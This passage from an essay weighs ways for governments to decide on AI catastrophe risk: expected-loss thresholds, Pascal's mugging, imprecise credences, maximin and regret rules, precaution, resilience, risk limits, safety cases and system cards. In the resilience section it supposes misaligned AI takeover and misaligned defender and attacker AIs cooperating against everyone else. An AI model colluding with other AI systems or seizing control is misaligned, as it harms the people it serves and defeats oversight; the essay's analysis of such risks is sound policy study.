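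Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a lot to reduce the risk. If she couldn't eliminate it, she might refuse to develop the technology. She would accept the remaining risk only if greater wealth could improve wellbeing without limit, and even then she would pay a lot for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. They make a strong case for the value of reducing the risk, but a government would still have to find research that reduced it.

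### Pascal's mugging

Some people suspect that any argument from a small chance of an enormous loss is a trick like Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Nick Bostrom later retold with Blaise Pascal as the victim. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds $10, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the stranger can do it, so the stranger promises $100 trillion, which makes the offer worth $100 on average. If Pascal becomes more doubtful, the stranger promises more.

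Someone could do the same with the safeguard by counting everyone who might ever live. If that raises the loss from 1,000 units to 10¹⁸, the threshold falls from 1% to 1 in 10¹⁷. Nobody can show that a risk is smaller than that, so the safeguard will always look worthwhile, and so will a safeguard against any other imaginable disaster.

One defence is to ignore every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But whether a risk falls below the cutoff depends on how finely people divide it. A danger with a probability of 1 in 100,000 might consist of a hundred scenarios at 1 in 10 million each, and someone who checked them one by one would ignore them all. Another defence is to limit how much any loss can count in the decision, though it is hard to say where to set the limit.

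Neither defence is needed when the probability is 1%. No airline would fly an aircraft with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing on its next flight, and nobody would call that caution a case of Pascal's mugging. Even counting only people alive today, a 0.4% chance of extinction means 32 million expected deaths. But Thorstad's complaint about invented probabilities also applies to the 0.4%, so a government should ask where that figure came from.

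A project's chance of preventing a catastrophe can also be tiny when the risk is large. Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% may work on a project with only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. If she justifies her work by multiplying that chance by an astronomical number of future lives, she is closer to Pascal's position than a government running a programme that would remove a tenth of the risk.

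### A range in place of a number

Someone who can't choose between 0.4% and 3% could keep the whole range. Philosophers call a degree of belief that covers a range of probabilities an "imprecise credence". For the safeguard, her range implies a result between a loss of 0.6 units and a gain of 2. She should buy if every probability in the range implies a gain, and shouldn't if none does. Here only some do, so the range alone doesn't settle whether she should buy.

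The main weakness of imprecise credences is that they give no answer in the cases where people most want one. Widening the range to be more honest about the uncertainty leaves even more cases without an answer. The ends of the range also need justifying, and it is hard to say why the lower end should be 0.4% and not 0.5%.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests a different pair of numbers. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides you haven't seen. You know of one star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, or 17%. As many as four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" of rolling one is 4/6, or 67%. If asked for a probability, you might say 33%, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. The gap between Belief and Plausibility reflects how much you don't know.

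Two experts who both say 25% could therefore mean very different things. One may know the odds well, so that her Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. The other may have almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn wants policymakers to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against it. A sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% might agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it.

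These are good questions, but the calculations that follow are harder to trust. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide whether the other 85% and 80% are evidence against a catastrophe or just ignorance, and then choose a rule for combining them. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part of the experts' evidence and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who formed different opinions from the same evidence.

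| What the analyst assumes about the remainder | Combining rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, with experts only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, with experts only 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
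| Evidence against, with experts only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The analyst's choices move the Belief from 3% to 32%, although the experts' estimates were only five percentage points apart. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming, and that the new numbers are as hard to get right as probabilities.

Lohn also expects that high Plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively. But the expert with almost no evidence, who finds catastrophe 99.7% plausible, must also find survival 99.9% plausible. A high Plausibility can therefore be a good reason to investigate, but it does little to justify alarm.

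### Maximin, regret and robustness

Some decision rules don't require judging which estimate is more likely. The next table applies them to a government that thinks the risk is either 0.4% or 3%. The government can do nothing, buy the safeguard or speed up AI. Speeding up brings benefits worth 4 units but multiplies the chance of the disaster by 1.5.

| Option | Average loss if the risk is 0.4% | Average loss if the risk is 3% | Largest regret if speeding up is impossible | Largest regret if speeding up is possible |
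|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy the safeguard | 4.6 | 28 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Speed AI up | 2 | 41 | – | 13 |

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst average losses are 30, 28 and 41, so the government should buy the safeguard. The rule's weakness is that it depends entirely on the most pessimistic estimate. If the government also considered Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, then under maximin it would pay almost 100 units for the same safeguard, even if everyone else said 0.4%.

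Ignoring probabilities altogether is no better. The worst possible loss is 1,000 without the safeguard and 1,001 with it, because the disaster may happen anyway. Under maximin, which compares only the worst cases, the government should therefore not buy the safeguard. By the same reasoning, nobody should pay for seat belts, since some crashes kill people who are wearing them.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available. If the government buys the safeguard and the risk is 0.4%, it will be 0.6 units worse off than if it had done nothing. If it does nothing and the risk is 3%, it will be 2 units worse off than if it had bought the safeguard. Buying has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule selects it.

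The last column shows a flaw in this rule, which is that an option the government rejects can still change its choice among the others. When speeding up is possible, buying the safeguard could leave the government 2.6 units worse off than the best option. The rule therefore now recommends doing nothing, even though the government has rejected speeding up. Anyone who controls the list of options could manipulate the decision by adding an option that will be rejected.

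Robust decision-making is a procedure that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and use what they learn to design a better one. They look for a policy that does acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for droughts.

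Water planners have reasonably good models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of superintelligence. Analysts would have to choose the possible futures by judgement, and could leave out the one that matters. They would also have to decide what counts as acceptable. If an acceptable option is one that does no more than 1 unit worse than the best option, the safeguard is acceptable when speeding up is impossible, but none of the three options is acceptable when speeding up is possible.

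The analysts might add a fourth option. Suppose the government can pay 0.2 units for monitoring that reveals whether the risk is 0.4% or 3% before it has to choose. It will then never be more than 0.2 units worse off than with the best of the other options. Monitoring therefore beats every option in the table under minimax regret and also meets the 1-unit standard.

But the answer has to arrive in time, and the government has to be able to act on it. *Radical Optionality* argues that building institutions able to govern transformative AI will take years, so governments must start before the technology arrives. Someone who thinks the technology is probably far away could still accept this argument, because hiring experts and learning how to test AI systems are fairly cheap.

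### Precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. It says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective, so a government would still need something like the threshold calculation to identify them.

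A stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this version forbids everything, including doing nothing. A government can't show that either building advanced AI or banning it is safe. A ban might leave people to die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure, or leave the most powerful systems to a dictator who ignored the ban.

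The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to defend the principle by limiting when it applies. He would use maximin only if people have no reliable probabilities, care fairly little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face an unacceptable outcome unless they take precautions. He also requires the feared outcomes to be realistic, which excludes cases like Pascal's mugging. AI clearly meets the condition about probabilities. Whether it meets the condition about gains depends on whom you ask, since a patient with an incurable illness could reasonably care more about the gains than a healthy person does.

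Kapoor and Narayanan describe the drawbacks of precaution in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think restrictions need stronger justification when they respond to harms that haven't happened, burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal process of making laws. By these standards, they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure and licences for AI models a drastic one.

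One of their examples is encryption. The US government once feared that criminals would use encryption to hide, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and even began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that precautions can do harm. But if officials were wrong to relax the rules, they could have found out and tightened them again, whereas they may not be able to correct a mistake about superintelligence.

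### Resilience as a rival answer

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put less effort into estimating or preventing AI catastrophe and more into resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They don't think governments can compromise between the two camps, because a policy that contains superintelligence may make ordinary misuse worse. They look instead for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their own view of AI turned out to be wrong.

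They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting institutions such as the free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example through research on AI risks and more technical expertise in government
- direct defences such as early warning systems, accident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- policies that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging companies to release their models openly

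They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. That is a slight exaggeration, since governments could spend the money on something else, but the regret would be small.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers can use them, but so can defenders, who also have better access to the systems they are protecting. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would work whether an attacker had used AI or a library.

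They also argue that restrictions gain little time, because openly available models are only months behind the most advanced ones. But they accept that a few months could help defenders who were ready to use the time.

The AI Futures Project accepts many of these proposals and has called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". It first disagrees with them about their category of "speculative" risks, which further research might show to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled it out. Narayanan and Kapoor put a takeover by misaligned AI in the same category. They say nuclear war is different, because its probability mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is, and more observations probably won't resolve that uncertainty.

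The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war depend on judgement too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. New facts, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan, could also change those forecasts sharply. The group admits that AI is harder to forecast, but considers the difference one of degree.

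It also recalls the first days of March 2020, when some commentators thought a global Covid-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China. The group thinks governments should have acted on their best guess. Covid is a convenient example, and the group also mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which points the other way. Its main point is that being very unsure whether something is safe is no reason to act as if it were, and this doesn't depend on either example.

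That is a fair criticism of anyone who ignores speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research to find out whether such risks are real, which is what the astronomers did with the asteroid. They never quite say that governments should ignore them, and the AI Futures Project presents that claim as its own interpretation of their essay.

The two sides disagree more sharply about whether resilience would work against a misaligned superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples involve human attackers, and defenders who can trust their tools. The AI Futures Project points out that if the defender's AI and the attacker's AI are both misaligned, they might cooperate against everyone else. A society also can't recover from extinction, so resilience would have to stop the disaster before it was complete.

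The fourth group of policies is the weakest part of the proposal. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them "cautiously" and say governments should be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government that encouraged open releases could stop future ones but not undo past ones. These policies could also do serious harm if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about AI, so they fail the pair's own test. Someone could consistently support the first three groups and reject the fourth.

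Governments have been slow to adopt the first three groups. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the US government's difficulty in passing laws and coordinating its agencies, which makes it tempting to restrict a few companies by executive order instead. There is also little public pressure. AI as Normal Technology reports that only about half a percent of Americans name AI or computer technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup polls. Spending on resilience is probably a good idea even if p(doom) is 0.01%, but a government that never does it will be no better prepared than one that spent the time debating the probability.

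### What institutions do

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio prepares for governments, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may impose rules that don't work, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. Narayanan and Kapoor start their essay against p(doom) from a similar difficulty. They write in AI as Normal Technology that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but governments still have to set priorities.

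By setting out the dilemma, the experts make clear that waiting is also a choice with drawbacks. But a government can't use the term to decide which mistake would be worse, or how much evidence is enough. According to Scribner, the 2026 edition said that current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. A government could take this as a reason to wait, or as a reason to prepare in the time it has left.

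Other industries set numerical limits on risk. US aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend that AI companies state how much risk they consider acceptable. But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them directly. They suggest using the limit to help decide which abilities would make a system too dangerous, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and then testing for those abilities.

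When a company or regulator publishes a risk limit, the public can see how much danger it is willing to impose on them, and can debate that without knowing the actual risk. But a limit can also hide how weak the evidence is. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10,000 a year, we would need about 30,000 years without one. Aviation engineers can test parts separately and learn from millions of flights, but a company that claimed its AI met such a limit would be relying mostly on judgement. Testing an AI's abilities is more practical, though the public then has to trust that the tests can find them.

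A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes several arguments an AI company could make, including that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. The first claim is the easiest to support with tests, but it will stop being true as systems become more capable.

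Critics can attack a safety case at its weakest step, which they can't do with a bare estimate of 10%. But the people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An AI company could make the same mistake with a much longer document, so someone who gains nothing from a release should review the argument and look for dangers it leaves out.

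Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model and rates the risk from misalignment in words such as "very low" and "low". If a rating changes from "very low" to "low", readers learn that the company thinks the danger has grown, but not by how much. The estimate could have gone from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 0.001% to 2%, and only the second change would cross the 1% threshold for the safeguard. Someone who sees only the new rating may also find "low" reassuring, although it is worse than "very low".

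A rating in words avoids the false precision of a figure like 0.13%, and the company can explain its reasons beside it. Its rating would be clearer with a rough range for each word and a stated period and outcome. Wilson and colleagues recommend that people who publish a risk estimate also say how strong the knowledge behind it is, so readers know whether more evidence could change it. Weak knowledge doesn't necessarily mean bad work, since even a careful assessor may have very little data.

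Readers would also need to know what rating would make the company delay a release. Without that, they can see that the company judged the risk acceptable, but not whether any level of risk would have made it stop.
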